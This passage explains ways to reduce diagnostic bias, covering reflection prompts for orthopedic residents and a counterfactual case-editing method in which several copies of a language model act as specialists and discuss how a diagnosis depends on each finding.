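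A good prompt should make doctors reject wrong suggestions without making them reject right ones. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a 2025 review of orthopedic education, describes a study of 79 residents who received cases in which the referring doctor had already suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was misleading, reflection reduced the share who accepted it from 25.9% to 17.6%. When the suggestion was correct, reflection raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%. However, *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis*, a 2026 review, concludes that many current debiasing methods have little or no effect on diagnostic accuracy.

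### Removing a finding from a language model's case

You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, applied a strict counterfactual question to language models. In counterfactual case editing, as they call their method, a model diagnoses a written case and then considers a version with one finding removed or altered, such as "no fever" instead of "fever". If the probability it gives its diagnosis falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the drop of 0.3 measures how much that diagnosis depended on the fever. Several copies of the model, acting as different medical specialists, discuss these results, and another copy makes the final diagnosis. Compared with prompting a model to reason step by step, the method raised average accuracy by 13.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model that did poorly on its own, and by 2.2 points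 for m1-7b, a small medical model that started out stronger.

The method also included a discussion between specialists, so editing does not account for all of the improvement. In a test on 30 cases, removing the editing step lowered Llama's accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%, a difference of only six cases, and removing the discussion also lowered it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested older models with simulated patients who insisted on a wrong self-diagnosis, and found that simpler prompts designed to counter the bias gave small and inconsistent improvements. People may respond differently from models, because researchers can give a model the edited case as if it were new, while a doctor who imagines the patient without a fever already knows about the fever.
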